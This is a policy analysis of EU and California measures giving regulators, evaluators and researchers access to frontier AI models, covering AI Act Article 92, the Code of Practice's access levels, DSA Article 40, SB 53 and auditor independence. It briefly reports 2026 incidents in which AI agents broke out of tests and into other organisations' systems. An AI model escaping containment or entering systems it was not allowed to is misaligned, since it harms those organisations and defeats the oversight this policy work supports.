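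### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules on access followed eight days later. So far the Commission has sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests covered safety, including independent outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

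On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

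That last remark is a good argument for inspections, because a company can answer every question honestly and still leave out an incident it never noticed. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack found gaps in OpenAI's transcripts only because they worked with the records themselves.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists doubt that the Act applies, but a Commission official argued that it could if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the Commission would have the least power over models that companies use only internally, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine.

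Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information", which implies it had not yet used Article 92 on either company. Bloomberg added that the probes could increase tensions with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies.

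The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not give details.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, but it did not provide for external audits, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Virkkunen nevertheless described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, contains a firmer commitment to outside testing. The people who chaired the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement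 reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to satisfy the Act in some other way.

Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must give evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, output scores, the model's written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

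The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is the weaker of the two, because it is hard to prove that a company didn't look for one. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, had proposed a clearer rule, exempting only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. A fixed period would have been easier to enforce and would have assured new evaluation groups of some demand for their work.

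The Code also provides for outside scrutiny after a model's release, which gives ordinary researchers their best chance of access. Companies have to give an adequate number of evaluators free access, publish their criteria for judging applications, and refrain from retaliating against people who test in good faith. These rules go some way towards the "safe harbor" that more than 200 researchers asked for in 2024. But companies still choose among the applicants, so researchers can point to the published criteria but have no right to be accepted.

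### Three levels of "appropriate" access

The Code often requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, but it defines three standards for judging whether a measure is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues matched a level of access to each standard.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
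| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| What evaluators can do | Question the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read its reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off | Also fine-tune on their own data, see output probabilities and filter responses, and change how the software picks words | Also read and change activations, use gradients, set their own training objective, and test the filters separately |
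| What the company tells them | Topics excluded from training, the system prompt, how well safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | Also how it ran its internal tests, and the deployed model's settings | Also the contents of its datasets, with full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update, or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

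Even the lowest level includes checkpoints and a helpful-only version, which the companies' ordinary research credits do not. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer the middle level. They consider it unlikely to pose a significant security risk, and expect existing safeguards such as API access and confidentiality agreements to handle most of the remaining risk. The middle level would restore, at least for approved evaluators, the fine-tuning that outsiders are losing through OpenAI's API. It would also give them the output probabilities they need to measure rare events.

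Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the match between levels and standards is an interpretation. It is based on public information about what companies had offered, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) leaves room for other readings. They treat the lowest level as the minimum that a company can offer, but warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code supports this warning with its principle that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. On that reading, the middle level should be the norm for the strongest models, and the lowest level should be an exception for models that are clearly safe.

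The scheme is also circular. "Best practice" means whatever AI companies generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so the standard requires little if they all offer evaluators little. The same definitions can raise the standard when one company offers more. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. By November, OpenAI had agreed to host Apollo Research on site for four months.

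The AI Office seems to be thinking along these lines. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations and asked for their views on the state of the art. Its questions include how long evaluators should stay, how they can widen an investigation once it has started, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report. A regulator could cite Anthropic's terms for METR when judging another company's offer. Companies may realise this and become more careful about what they volunteer.

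### A right that social media researchers already have

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives researchers who study social media in Europe a legal route to company data that people who study AI models lack. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

1. A researcher proposes a project on systemic risks in the EU, such as the effects of a recommendation system on elections or on children's health. She applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is often Ireland.
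2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding, needs the data and can protect them. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends the platform a request, and the platform has to give her the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

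A separate rule covers posts and other data that are already public on the platform. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it, and they apply directly to the company.

The results so far are mixed. The largest platforms had to follow the Act from August 2023, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Even access to public data, which anyone with an account can see, has needed enforcement. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers.

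Still, an AI equivalent of Article 40 would have an important advantage over Article 92, because researchers would choose the questions. It might let a vetted researcher ask the AI Office for six months of fine-tuning access and output probabilities on a particular closed model. The company could propose a safer method but could not turn her down over her choice of topic. Outsiders could then repeat the insecure-code experiment on OpenAI's models after January 2027.

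The rules would need some changes. A helpful-only model, unlike a dataset, might help someone plan a cyberattack, so the researcher would have to work on the company's servers with a cap on her use. Each request she sends to the model would also cost money, while a platform can copy a dataset cheaply. Companies would have a new reason to resist if they had to pay for the processors, so public computing credits would be a sensible way to cover the cost. The regulator would also need staff who could judge whether a proposed experiment was safe, and the AI Office would have to find those people while hiring for its own inspections.

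### California: a public cluster and a duty to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers both transparency and compute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A group of technical experts and members from universities, labour organisations and public-interest groups must design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The state should try to place it within the University of California.

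CalCompute is meant to widen access to computing and support AI that is safe, ethical and fair. An ordinary researcher could benefit from it more directly than from any other measure in this section, because she would not need a company's consent. She can't apply yet, because the CalCompute part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law also doesn't set the cluster's size. Like the federal NAIRR pilot, CalCompute could support many small projects or a few large ones, and nothing guarantees that any of them would examine AI systems.

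The rest of SB 53 concerns companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

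These reporting duties give researchers more information but no new way to check it. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that outside evaluators had a small role. But researchers can compare companies' reports, and a company that never uses outside evaluators now has to disclose that. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits of large developers, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

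### Auditors whom the company hires

California's legislature took up AI audits again in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, both introduced in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's original SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them.

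The two ideas complement each other, since a certificate means little if anyone can issue one. But legal protection would give companies a reason to prefer a lenient auditor over the demanding one they would choose if they only wanted to find their faults. A register that includes complaints would help the state notice auditors who behave badly, but it would do less about honest auditors who are easily satisfied.

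Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The company under audit hires the auditor, so the law creates work for specialist firms but doesn't help academics who want to investigate their own questions. Annual audits also have an advantage over the embedded evaluations of 2026, which cover particular questions for a few weeks or months, because the auditor returns each year and can check whether the company fixed the problems found in the last audit.

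The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026 also includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Measure | Who gets what, and from whom | Does an ordinary researcher gain? | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts get access from the company, by order | Only if the Commission appoints her | When the Commission will use it, and whether it covers incidents during testing |
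| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators get access from companies that signed | Possibly, if a company accepts her | What counts as appropriate access |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers get data from large platforms, through a regulator | Yes, but the right covers platforms' data | Whether the EU will create an equivalent for AI models |
| SB 53, CalCompute | Researchers get computing power from the state | Yes, if the state builds it | Funding, size and who has priority |
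| SB 53, disclosure | The public gets documents and the state gets incident reports, from large developers | She can read the published documents | How much detail companies will give |
| SB 315 | An auditor gets access from the company that hires it | No | How thorough the audits will be |
| White House accord | An external auditor gets access from a company that volunteers | No | Whether companies will keep to it |

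### Trade secrets

Companies' main objection to compulsory access is that outsiders could leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues raise the subtler risk that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, for example by suggesting a method she had seen work elsewhere.

Companies can protect sensitive information with practices from other industries, such as giving inspectors temporary accounts and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, add that safeguards for remote evaluations need to protect the evaluators as well as the company's data. The EU's rules protect both to some extent. The Commission's experts have to keep business secrets confidential, and the company may have to stop recording what the experts do.

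This answer is good enough when only a few people, all under legal duties, have access. It works less well for an AI version of Article 40, which could involve hundreds of researchers at universities whose security varies widely. A regulator could start with forms of access that reveal little, such as questioning old models, and require more checks before letting researchers see activations or train a helpful-only version.

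### Cost

Audits are expensive for a small company but cheap relative to revenue for the companies these laws target. At the rough price Brundage and colleagues give, the lowest level of audit would cost a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million between 0.06% and 0.12% of a year's revenue. A deeper audit at $5 million would cost it 1%, and the largest developers have many times that company's revenue.

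Staff time and delay are probably the greater burden. Engineers have to set up access and answer questions, and a developer that keeps improving a model during a 20-day evaluation may release a different version from the one evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle evaluators and agreeing on standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate new ones each time. Laws could also help, since a common rule on redactions would have spared Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators some of the bargaining of October 2026.

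### Captured auditors

Governments have several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. EU rules require the Commission to appoint its own experts. The think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators. The AI Office has asked whether evaluators should rotate, or wait before taking a job at a company they examined. Rotation is cheap and addresses friendships between auditors and staff, but it doesn't change who pays the auditors.

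The European Commission must consider contracts with developers when it judges an expert's independence, though they do not automatically disqualify anyone. Very few groups know how to examine the strongest models from the inside, and most of them learned by working with the companies. If the Commission treated every agreement as a conflict of interest, it would lose the people with the most relevant experience. It would do better to treat payment as a more serious conflict than unpaid access, and to pair an experienced evaluator with someone who has never worked with the company.
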